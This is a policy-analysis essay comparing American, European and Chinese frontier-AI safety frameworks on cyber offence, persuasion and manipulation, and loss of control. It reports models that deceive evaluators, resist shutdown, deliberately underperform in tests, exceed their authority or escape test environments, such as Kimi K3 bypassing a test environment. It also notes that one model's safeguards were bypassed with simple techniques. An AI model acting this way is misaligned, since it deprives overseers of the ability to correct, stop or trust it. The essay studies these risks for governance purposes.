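A model that finds software flaws can be used to repair them or exploit them. Whether it helps defenders or attackers depends largely on who gets it first and how quickly fixes spread. In an example with invented figures, a defender uses a new model to find a flaw on the day the model is finished and reports it to the software's maker. The maker issues a fix ten days later, and half of all users have installed it by day 40. If attackers also get the model on the first day, they have 40 days in which at least half of the systems are vulnerable, and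 no fix is available for the first ten. If they get the model two weeks later, they have 26 days, and the fix is already available to all users.

Company thresholds mostly ignore how much a model helps defenders. OpenAI counts a model's ability to find and exploit flaws towards its High and Critical levels, regardless of how many flaws the model helps to repair. Meta came closer to considering defenders in 2025, because one outcome it wanted to prevent was a model exploiting serious unknown flaws in popular software before defenders could find and fix them. Companies consider defensive value later, when they decide who may use the model. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release in April 2026 and gave a preview to a few dozen organisations, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude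 Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* describes this group as an elite consortium, and most of the members it names are large American companies. In June Anthropic began selling one underlying model in two forms. According to The Hacker News' *AI Safety*, the public gets Claude Fable 5, which has filters against cyber misuse, and vetted users get Claude Mythos 5, which lacks them.

Such filters also stop legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face staff wanted a model to help analyse the intrusion. The safeguards on American frontier models hindered the analysis, so the staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) links the episode to Chinese developers' common argument that security teams can inspect open models and adapt them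 for defence.

In August 2026, Z.ai tested that argument on its own model GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face used. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws in software. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model also became much better at exploiting them, which the company had not intended. The model's score on ExploitBench, the benchmark of 41 flaws that the British and American evaluators had used to test Kimi K3, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Z.ai ran these tests itself, but its figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match the official evaluators', which makes its figure for GLM-5.3 more credible.

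Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for further testing and meanwhile gave selected security partners controlled access. It said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* quotes a company post saying that an open world "must also have an open shield". In the same post, the company acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after release. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that co-founder Tang Jie called the model "ready for cyber defense".

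A two-week delay gives defenders a head start, but many fixes take longer than two weeks to reach users, and an attacker can keep an open model permanently. Later tests suggest the concern was justified. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security company Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 complex attacks in simulation. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model. Astra completed nine of ten in a separate set of tests. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, and that simple techniques could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards. Anthropic sells access to a competing closed model, which is a reason for some caution about its findings, but NIST also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable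 open-weight model for cyber tasks, about four months behind the leading American systems.

Two months later, on 29 October, AI Safety in China reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi was also curbing help with cyber offence. In July, Kimi K3 had attempted every attack the evaluators set it. Restrictions on the company's own service cannot affect copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

No official Chinese text required Z.ai to wait, and none specifies how good a model must be at finding security flaws before a company should hold it back. Chinese rules in force since 2021 do, however, require makers of network products to report a security flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it, and forbid anyone to pass undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The October 2026 draft export controls would go further and ban the export of systems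 with powerful cyber capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with posting such a model's weights online. AI Safety in China nevertheless concluded that the controls would not end open-weight releases.

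## Persuasion and manipulation

American and Chinese documents differ more on persuasion than on weapons or cyberattack, and Western developers also disagree with one another about it. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks. Chinese regulators set no limit on how persuasive a model may be, but since 2022 they have required services that can sway public opinion to register their algorithms. Since July 2026, they have also had rules for chatbots that form emotional bonds with users.

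The drafters disagree partly because they had different kinds of influence in mind. Persuasion means changing what people believe or do, and it includes honest argument. Manipulation does the same by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. Disinformation is false content that someone spreads on purpose, whether or not anybody believes it. Emotional dependence is a user's reliance on a system for comfort or company. It can develop unintentionally, but it makes the user easier to manipulate.

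A model can be very persuasive without saying anything false, so an evaluator who counted only false claims would miss a model that persuaded people with true ones. But persuasion often comes with inaccuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Some training methods made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion tended to make its claims less accurate.

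### OpenAI's removal and Google DeepMind's addition

The trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattack, CBRN weapons and autonomy. It graded models by their effect on an individual. A Medium model could write material about as persuasive as an ordinary news article. A High model could move a random person to one side of a polarised issue, such as a presidential election, and a Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI could not release a model that was still at High after safeguards. In August 2024, the company rated GPT-4o's text persuasion just above the Medium threshold.

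Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion as a category. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It relies instead on rules against using its products for political campaigning, its published guidelines for model behavior, and investigations of influence operations.

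OpenAI's reason is convincing for a single misleading conversation, which will rarely kill anyone and whose effect may wear off. It is weaker for an election, which is hard to rerun. In an invented example, 10 million people vote, one in five discusses the election with the same model, and 3% of those switch from candidate A to candidate B as a result. These 60,000 switches move the margin by 120,000 votes, enough to reverse a one-point win for A. Yet the model did not change the votes of 97% of the people it talked to, so it might not have reached High under the old framework either. The example also assumes that the model pushes everyone towards the same candidate. If rival campaigns used equally good models, much of the effect could cancel out.

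Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold is narrower than OpenAI's old category. Flynn and colleagues explain that it covers a model that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in particular high-stakes settings. The change must occur during interactions with the model, and the likely result must be additional harm on a severe scale. An advertiser's chatbot that slightly increases shoe sales falls far short of this threshold. Read literally, the threshold also excludes a model that makes a fake video for other people to share, because the viewers never interact with the model.

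The threshold builds on the company's earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people. Flynn and colleagues say the company still needs to understand and measure the risk better. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels to identify less extreme risks sooner, but they cover only some domains, which the announcement does not name. A tracked level for manipulation would be useful because a model could sway many people slightly long before it could change anyone's beliefs substantially.

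The EU code of practice comes closer to the election example because its entry on harmful manipulation, which METR uses in its template, concerns large populations. The entry covers manipulation through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, and the code singles out long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Companies that signed the code, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have to assess this risk even if their own frameworks do not cover it.

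Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for persuasion. Meta, which did not sign the code, covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons in its February 2025 framework. The Western companies disagree mostly about whether persuasion can do enough harm to be classed with weapons. All of them restrict deceptive or political uses of their products in other policies.

Federal documents never treated persuasion as a dangerous capability the way they treated bioweapons. Biden's executive order did not include it among its three examples of dangerous capabilities. NIST's AI 600-1 covers large-scale disinformation in its entry on information integrity, and over-reliance and "emotional entanglement" in its entry on the relationship between people and AI. The Trump administration's Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation from AI 600-1's parent framework,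 but it also told officials to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and to look for malign foreign influence through rival countries' AI. The federal government's remaining concern about persuasion is thus largely with how foreign AI might influence Americans.

California's SB 53 leaves persuasion out of its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition does include theft by false pretences that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, so a large enough automated fraud would qualify.

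### Public opinion and companionship in Chinese rules

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, issued by the CAC and three other agencies, took effect in March 2022. They require providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" to file with the regulator within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the type of algorithm and the provider's assessment of its own security. The quoted phrase comes from 2018 rules, which applied it to forums, chat groups, short-video and livestreaming services, and any other service that lets the public express opinions or can mobilise people to take specific action. The CAC extended the same filing requirement to generative AI in 2023.

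"Capability" here refers to the service and its reach. A company may have to file a chatbot that is open to millions of people even if it is bad at persuasion, but it does not have to file a highly persuasive model that it uses only internally. The 2022 rules also forbid providers from manipulating search results or trending-topic lists to influence opinion, and from using algorithms that encourage addiction. None of these rules requires anyone to measure how much a model changes people's minds.

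Legal scholars at Nanjing University have proposed something closer to a capability rule. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that the scholars' draft of a basic AI law would treat activities as high-risk if the AI's capacity for "social mobilization", among other things, could trigger systemic risk. The draft would ban the manipulation of minors outright. But it is only a recommendation, and two articles in state media the same month argued against passing a comprehensive AI law.

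TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework has covered influence since its first version in 2024. Under the "cognitive" domain, TC260 warned that personalised services could worsen information cocoons and that AI could serve "cognitive warfare". It included in cognitive warfare fake news and images, interference in other countries' affairs, and networks of automated accounts that shape public values and set the topics of online discussion. These are methods of mass persuasion, and only some depend on falsehood. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 still names cognitive warfare.

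Chinese scholars of international relations also use the term "cognitive warfare". In *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* (2025), Jia Zifang and Wang Dong argue that generative AI makes cognitive warfare more effective because it produces large amounts of material quickly and cheaply. They also expect the material to evolve faster than people could rewrite it, and to pollute shared information for a long time. The danger they describe is that states become more divided and more likely to fight, and a developer would learn little about that danger by testing one model's persuasiveness before release.

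Sheehan and Singer noted that TC260 added emotional dependence in version 2.0, as one of the ethical risks of humanlike interaction. A researcher told China Daily (2025) that the new section went beyond familiar subjects such as harmful content and "cognitive confrontation". In version 3.0, TC260 lists "emotional dependence and manipulation" among the risks of embodied AI, along with people mistaking a machine for a person and machines crossing physical boundaries. The possible results include psychological harm.

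The CAC and four other agencies issued binding interim measures on AI companions on 10 April 2026, between these two versions. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer continuous emotional interaction. They took effect on 15 July and are China's first regulations on AI companions, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*.

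Providers may not offer minors virtual intimate relationships, including virtual partners and family members. Users under 14 need a parent's consent for the permitted services, and providers must offer separate modes for different age groups. China Daily's *New rules on AI set to protect minors* (2026) adds that services may not generate content for minors that encourages unsafe behaviour, triggers extreme emotions or promotes harmful habits. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures also require safeguards against addiction for users in general and extra protection for older people.

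China's final measures on humanlike AI are milder than the December 2025 draft. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) had warned that the draft could impose significant new burdens on companies. The draft covered humanlike AI in general, but the final measures exclude tutoring bots and productivity assistants. The draft would also have required a person to take over a conversation when a user mentioned suicide. Providers must now "take necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The agencies also encourage companion services for childcare and elder care, so they evidently want the industry to grow.

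*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describes the measures as the first to make "humanlike inducement", the influence a system gains by seeming human, the core risk. The idea is close to manipulation in Google DeepMind's sense, but the measures use a different kind of threshold. The December draft required a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, numbers that are easy to check and unrelated to the model's skill. Google DeepMind would have to establish how much a model changes people's beliefs, and a model could reach Google DeepMind's threshold before it had any users.

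### A lonely user and an undecided voter

Official Chinese documents still contain nothing like OpenAI's old persuasion category, which is usually what people mean when they say that China ignores persuasion. This fits the 2024 finding that Chinese documents seldom recognised persuasion as a dangerous capability, although Shanghai AI Laboratory does test for it. Whether China ignores the harm itself depends on the case.

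A companion app might sell a lonely man time with a virtual girlfriend. Whenever he tries to end a conversation, she says she will be miserable without him, and he ends up paying for more hours than he can afford. The model behind the app may be small and years old. No American frontier safety framework would cover this case, because the harm to one user is far too small. The EU code would cover it only if the app distorted the behaviour of a large population.

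The Chinese measures apply directly to this app and require its provider to guard against addiction and intervene in a crisis. The December draft also prohibited emotional manipulation and "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions, and Han Kun's account suggests that the final text still addresses this concern. The man could still have his virtual girlfriend, since only minors lose access altogether.

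Western law gives him some protection. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation, though a lawyer would have to argue that loneliness counts. California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025 that require providers to tell users they are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Xin's *Are We Still Rational Actors* discusses the US lawsuits over companion apps and the limits of the two state laws. The app in this case could comply with both laws and still make the man feel guilty for logging off.

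Xin Yanyan of Fudan University compares the two state laws with the Chinese draft in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026). In her reading, American lawmakers treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide what kind of relationship they want, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. She sees Chinese regulators as starting from the user's vulnerability and requiring designers to build in social values. This contrast is fair for adults but overstated for children, because when a provider knows that a user is a minor, California also requires regular reminders to take a break and measures against sexually explicit content.

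A general-purpose chatbot that millions of people ask about politics could shift many of them towards one party in the weeks before an election without ever lying, if it had learned which true facts persuade which people. The EU code covers this case most clearly. Google DeepMind's threshold could cover it if the company counted an election as a high-stakes setting and the resulting harm as severe. OpenAI's rules against political campaigning might not cover it if no campaign was using the model and the slant came from its training. Anthropic's thresholds, Meta's framework and SB 53 do not apply.

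In China, a chatbot that could sway public opinion would have to pass a security assessment and file with regulators before launch. But the prescribed content tests score answers one at a time, so they could miss a chatbot that persuades people through answers that are each accurate and lawful. TC260's entry on cognitive warfare describes part of this problem but is not binding. The 2023 generative AI measures would not apply if a Chinese company offered the chatbot only abroad, where most voters in competitive elections live.

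| Document | Companion app, lonely adult | Chatbot that shifts voters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | No | No threshold; campaigning rules |
| Google DeepMind, third edition | No, unless harm is severe in scale | Possibly |
| EU code of practice | Only if it affects a large population | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if manipulation is likely to cause significant harm | Only if it manipulates or deceives |
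| California and New York companion laws | Disclosure and crisis procedures | No |
| Chinese companion measures | Yes | No, unless it is also a companion |
| Chinese algorithm and generative AI rules | Ban on addictive recommendation algorithms | Filing and content tests |
| TC260 framework (not binding) | Names emotional dependence | Names cognitive warfare |

China has stricter rules than the United States to protect lonely users from manipulation, while the European code deals better with the manipulation of voters. Binding rules in China and the United States do not require developers to assess how persuasive their models are.

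### Whose influence the rules protect

Critics of this comparison can object that the Chinese government regulates influence over public opinion to protect its own influence. On that view, the filing duty should not count as a safeguard against manipulation, because it protects the state's monopoly on propaganda rather than the people exposed to it.

The objection is largely right about the rules on public opinion. The 2022 rules require providers to uphold "mainstream" values, and political offences come first in content security. A chatbot could pass every test while moving people towards official positions, but it would fail if it made an honest and accurate case against the Communist Party's rule. The Ministry of State Security shows the same concern in *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!*, a warning carried by the news site Huanqiu. The ministry explains how people plant false material online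 so that models absorb it and repeat it as the "standard answer". Most of its examples are commercial, such as invented product reviews, but it also warns that foreign forces could exploit the practice and endanger political security.

The companion measures are harder to explain this way. Article 1, in the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), puts national security and the public interest ahead of citizens' rights, but Chinese regulations routinely open like that. A ban on virtual boyfriends for teenagers does little to suppress dissent, though the government may have another interest in it. In version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 worried that AI was challenging the traditional social order by upending conventional views on employment, childbirth and education. A government that wants more marriages and births has its own reasons to dislike virtual partners, but the rules protect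 teenagers whatever the motive.

American policy has a milder version of the same bias. CAISI counted how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and the Action Plan included no request for a similar count of American government narratives in American models. But no American law requires a chatbot to promote official values, and private evaluators are free to test for either slant.

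To show the difference, an evaluator could have a model argue for a government policy with one group of people and against it with another, then measure how far each group's views move. Under Google DeepMind's threshold, a large shift in either direction would be a warning sign, but a Chinese content reviewer reading the transcripts might object only to the arguments against the policy.

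## Autonomy and loss of control

Loss of control is an outcome in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It could result from autonomy, a model's ability to pursue long tasks, acquire resources, copy itself or do AI research without human direction. Weapons, cyberattack and persuasion, by contrast, are dangerous mostly because of what people might do with a model. Siddiqui and colleagues found in 2024 that Chinese documents mentioned autonomy far less often than American ones. Since then, TC260 has added preventing loss of control to its framework's principles, and Xi Jinping has spoken publicly about loss of control. Trump revoked the US executive order that had defined models evading human control as a danger. Specialists still disagree about what Chinese leaders mean by "loss of control".

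### Ideas grouped under "autonomy" and "control"

Suppose a software company tells an AI agent to make one of its programs run faster. If the agent works for two days without anyone checking on it, that is long unsupervised action. METR measures this ability by how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes half the time. If the agent starts copies of itself on other machines, that is self-replication. If the program trains the agent's successor, the agent is automating AI research. If the agent reports that the program passed a test that it failed, the agent is deceiving its overseers.

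"Self-awareness" is harder to define. It can mean that the agent experiences itself as a being, which nobody knows how to test, or only that it has accurate information about its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. Researchers call the second situational awareness and can test for it.

An operational failure is an ordinary error, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder because its stored notes are out of date. Political control concerns the state's power over a company and its technology. For example, a ministry may want to make the company register the agent, restrict the agent's answers and run it on Chinese chips.

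Each of these can happen without the others. An agent can delete a folder without deceiving anyone, and an agent that automates research may do exactly what its supervisors want. A model could obey every instruction from an American company and be beyond the control of a Chinese ministry.

Western researchers have not agreed on a definition of loss of control either. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, found that existing definitions differ and proposed three degrees based on the severity and duration of the harm. In a "deviation", a system departs from what people wanted, but the harm is limited. In "bounded" loss of control, the harm is serious, but people can still contain it at great cost. In "strict" loss of control, people cannot regain control. The deleted folder would be a deviation, and TC260's scenario of AI competing with humanity for control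 would be strict loss of control if AI won.

### Developers' thresholds and the European code

American developers concentrate on automated AI research, partly because it could speed up progress towards every other dangerous capability. Their main worry is recursive self-improvement. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* describes this as a process in which AI systems build successive generations of more powerful AI at ever faster speeds. In a simple model with invented figures, the first generation takes 12 months to build, and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before:

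*time to build generation n = 12 months × 0.8^(n − 1)*

The fifth generation takes about five months and the tenth about seven weeks, so people have less time to check each model before it starts building the next. If improvements became harder to find or computing power ran short, each generation could instead take longer than the last.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with a 2024 baseline. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI studies long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining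 of safeguards, but has set no thresholds for them. The 2023 trial version counted the ability to survive and replicate without human help towards its highest level of autonomy.

Before its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy also had two levels for AI research. The lower level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely at Anthropic, and the higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. National Law Review cites one developer's report that its model led 26% of internal research and development tasks by August 2026. That figure alone cannot show whether a model has reached such a level, because a model might lead a quarter of the tasks without making the whole programme much faster, for example if progress is limited by the computing power for experiments or by the people who decide what to try next.

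Google DeepMind has separate levels for accelerating and automating AI research, and it treats misalignment separately from both. A misaligned model pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. According to Digital Watch, the company's updated protocols address AI that could override its operators' control or their attempts to shut it down. Under the framework, the company tracks whether a model has enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control if nobody took extra precautions. One precaution is to monitor the model's written reasoning automatically, which works only while that reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

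Flynn and colleagues point out that a company with a model that can accelerate AI research would probably use it in its own development work, where it could do a great deal of damage if misaligned. This is a good reason to review safety cases before large internal deployments as well as before public releases.

Of the Western documents, the EU code covers loss of control most broadly. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes among the possible causes misalignment, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, a model's resistance to having its goals changed, power-seeking, and "self-reasoning". Self-reasoning is a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings, for example by recognising that someone is evaluating it. This list is closer to TC260's scenario than OpenAI's two thresholds are, although "self-reasoning" refers to a testable ability, while TC260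 uses the term "self-awareness".

### California's law and federal silence

California's SB 53 includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" in its definition of catastrophic risk. The same harm threshold applies as for weapons, so escape alone would not qualify. Large developers must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

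No current federal document defines the danger as clearly. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework comes closest. According to National Law Review, it counts "the ability to shut down, modify, or have human intervention into systems" among practical approaches to safety. But the framework is voluntary and was written for any organisation that uses AI, so this advice applies as much to a bank's loan software as to a frontier model. Of NIST's two texts on generative AI, AI 600-1 has no separate entry for loss of control among its 12 risks, and AI 800-1 concerns deliberate misuse, which excludes a model that acts without anyone's instructions.

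The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for research into interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), AI control and robustness, on the grounds that the military and other users find it hard to rely on systems they cannot predict. The plan's list of national security risks for CAISI to evaluate includes cyberattacks and weapons but does not mention loss of control. In February 2026, NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents, mainly covering security and how agents from different companies work together.

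The omission does not prove that federal officials are unconcerned, since CAISI cannot publish new assessments and officials may discuss the subject in private. But Hung and colleagues found that federal documents in general seldom mention AI pursuing its own goals, so the gap extends well beyond the Action Plan.

### The framework's scenario from version 1.0 to version 3.0

TC260 first described a scenario of this kind in the last item of version 1.0's list of risks, under ethics. It warned that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from humans. In the official English translation, TC260 says "there is a risk" of this, but in the Chinese text, The Straits Times reports, it said only that it could not rule this out.

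Version 1.0 also used "loss of control" to mean an ordinary control failure. In an entry on AI in finance, energy and transport, TC260 listed it with interruptions and declining performance as a problem that improper use or an outside attack could cause. A search for the phrase would therefore return passages about both control failures and a struggle for power between people and machines. None of the four governance principles mentioned loss of control in either sense.

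In version 2.0, TC260 kept the scenario and added a trigger. It warns of "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence", after which AI might acquire resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and end up "vying with humanity for control" (translated by Jiang (2025) in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). The suddenness matters for regulation. When abilities grow gradually, a regulator can set an early-warning level, like the yellow line in the Shanghai framework, and strengthen the safeguards when a model crosses it. But a model whose abilities leap could pass both the warning level and the dangerous level between two tests.

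TC260 also added a fifth principle to version 2.0, on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. A new addendum on trustworthy AI supports this principle by requiring ultimate human control and value alignment, which means making a system's aims match human values. Carnegie Endowment researchers saw these changes as a sign of growing concern about loss of control. A reader could still regard loss of control as remote, because the scenario was explicitly about the future.

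In the preface to Version 3.0, TC260 says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development through autonomous learning and recursive self-improvement. It urges attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of that development will exceed people's ability to predict and control it. TC260 could have heard this argument at least a year earlier. In July 2025, the computer scientist Zheng Nanning warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. He had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, on AI that April.

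Version 3.0's entry on "behaviour deviating from expectations" covers models that deceive evaluators, refuse instructions, exceed their authority in order to complete a task, or obtain permissions and resources that nobody granted them. A box beside the entry cites reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately underperformed in tests, or left a test environment and entered real systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety test results harder to trust. Such behaviour has been reported in Chinese as well as American models. According to the Straits Times, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 bypassed a British test environment in August 2026.

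TC260 also changed its principles. In version 1.0, it promised timely action on risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By version 3.0, it had added risks to human survival and development. In the fifth principle, it now singles out agents whose behaviour escapes control, and it calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

| Version | What might happen | Where TC260 discusses it | Governance principle |
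|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, Sept 2024 | AI seeks resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control | Last item under ethical risks | None on loss of control |
| 2.0, Sept 2025 | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Derivative risks | Fifth principle added, on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control |
| 3.0, Sept 2026 | Self-improving AI develops faster than people can predict or control; models deceive testers or resist shutdown | Preface and all three classes of risk | Fifth principle names agents and calls for monitoring, warnings and emergency response |

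The most significant change across the three editions is the shift from treating loss of control as an ethical risk to treating it as an engineering problem. Developers can do little today about an ethical risk to future society, but they can check whether a model hides its abilities from evaluators. TC260 does not specify how often a model would have to do this before the developer must stop.

### Rules for agents

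China's more practical measures concern AI agents. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, became popular in early 2026. AI Safety in China reports that it made agent safety a national concern and drew responses from cybersecurity authorities, state media and senior officials. That spring, TC260 published a 90-page report on agents. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, TC260 organised the risks around an agent's perception, planning, memory and action, and identified 11 threats.

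Most of these were near-term problems, such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools, and one failure setting off another. Some of the remedies went further, limiting how much an agent may do on its own and providing ways for people to intervene. TC260 also proposed eight new standards and wanted six of them within a year or two. They covered testing, communication and cooperation between agents, and ways of classifying agents by use.

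The joint policy on agents of 8 May 2026 defines an agent as an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, according to Caixin's summary in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software vulnerabilities. Under the policy, developers should get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Users should know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final say.

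In this context, "operational loss of control" reads most naturally as a malfunction. The lawyers writing on Mondaq understand it similarly. They mention out-of-control behaviour together with agents exceeding their permissions, and most of their examples involve a company losing money or data. But the duties to intervene and block would also apply to an agent that resisted its operator, so the policy could cover misalignment even if its drafters were thinking of faulty software.

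Giving users the final say is difficult when an agent takes many actions. An agent can ask its user to approve a flight purchase, but if it asked about each of thousands of small changes to a company's software, the user would soon approve everything without reading it. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which actions are important enough to need approval.

The annex on agents in Framework 3.0, which at nine pages is the longest of the three, addresses that problem by requiring human approval only for high-risk operations. OhmyNews reports that China had already issued a guidance standard on agents' identities, GB/Z 185-2026, and that the annex extends this approach to an agent's whole life, including shutting down any processes still running after it is retired. The annex is no more binding than the rest of the framework, but China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks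 necessary* (2026) reports that Wen Yuheng, the law professor who explained the new edition on state television, expects regulators to use it as a benchmark.

Limiting permissions has an advantage over measuring capabilities because it does not require knowing a model's goals or how capable it is. An agent that can read a company's accounts but cannot make payments will not empty the bank account, either by mistake or on purpose. Apollo Research similarly advises governments and companies to act now on where they deploy AI, what tools it can use and what permissions it has, since they cannot yet reliably detect or prevent misalignment.

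The method works less well for agents that do AI research, the case that most worries American developers. These agents need access to training code and a great deal of computing power, so even their minimum permissions are extensive. A sufficiently capable agent might also get around its limits, the danger that TC260 describes elsewhere in version 3.0. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, said on 1 September that frontier models bypassing test environments and attacking real systems called for particular vigilance, according to Outlook India.

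China is preparing a mandatory standard on agent safety. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reports that by the end of July, the authorities had approved the project and standard-setters had published a separate draft on how agents interact with one another and with outside tools. Chinese law forbids companies to sell products or provide services that fail a mandatory standard, whereas a "recommended" standard such as GB/T 45654 has no direct legal force. Brian Tse of Concordia AI said the mandatory agent standard would be the first of its kind in the world, according to Outlook India.

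The standard's importance for loss of control will depend on what it tests. If it checked only identities, permissions and approvals, it could pass an agent that behaved well during testing but badly afterwards. A standard that tested whether an agent accepts correction and shutdown would be closer to what Google DeepMind's document and the EU code describe. It would also bind every provider it covered, which neither of those documents does.

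### Xi Jinping's speech and the meaning of "control"

Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, his first in-person appearance there. He asked how people should get along with thinking machines, called for close attention to inherent and derivative risks, and said AI should "always remain under human control". According to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, this speech was the first time he is known to have used the term "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) specifically about AI. In January he had used it about future technologies in general.

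In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions to the speech, Arcesati warns that the related word "controllable" (*kekong*, 可控), a long-standing term in Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Officials often pair it with "independent" when they want Chinese companies to stop relying on foreign chips and software. An AI system could therefore be controllable because it obeys the Communist Party, because hackers cannot take it over, or because no foreign government can cut off its supplies.

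She thinks "loss of control" in the speech probably refers to AI systems going wrong, but doubts that it shows concern about misalignment as Western safety researchers understand it. Xi's mention of "inherent" risks is one hint that he meant problems in the systems themselves, because TC260 uses the same word for flaws in a model's design. But an essay published in the party's leading theoretical journal the day before the speech interpreted human control more widely, as preserving people's own judgement and power in an age of AI. Even a perfectly obedient machine could threaten both if people stopped thinking for themselves.

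Chinese experts who wrote about Framework 2.0 for the regulator's readers had been much more explicit. In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory said the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and he placed humanity's long-term survival beside national security and social stability. Jiang reports that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, similarly said the new principle must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. The Straits Times reports that a commentary on the CAC's site also mentioned the possibility of "AI breaking loose".

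These passages leave little doubt that some influential Chinese experts mean the same thing by loss of control as Western researchers do. They are weaker evidence of what the leadership means. Wang's laboratory develops tests for frontier risks, so he has a professional interest in the subject, and both men were explaining a technical framework ten months before Xi spoke. But the CAC published these views, which suggests that it considered them an acceptable interpretation.

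Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, notes that Xi's speech called for new laws, technical monitoring of risks and emergency response. Two months later, TC260 put almost the same list into version 3.0's principle on preventing loss of control, together with Xi's phrase about AI always remaining under human control. There it singled out the danger of agents whose behaviour escapes control. "Loss of control" therefore has a technical meaning at least among the officials and experts who turn Xi's words into guidance, though this does not show what Xi himself meant.

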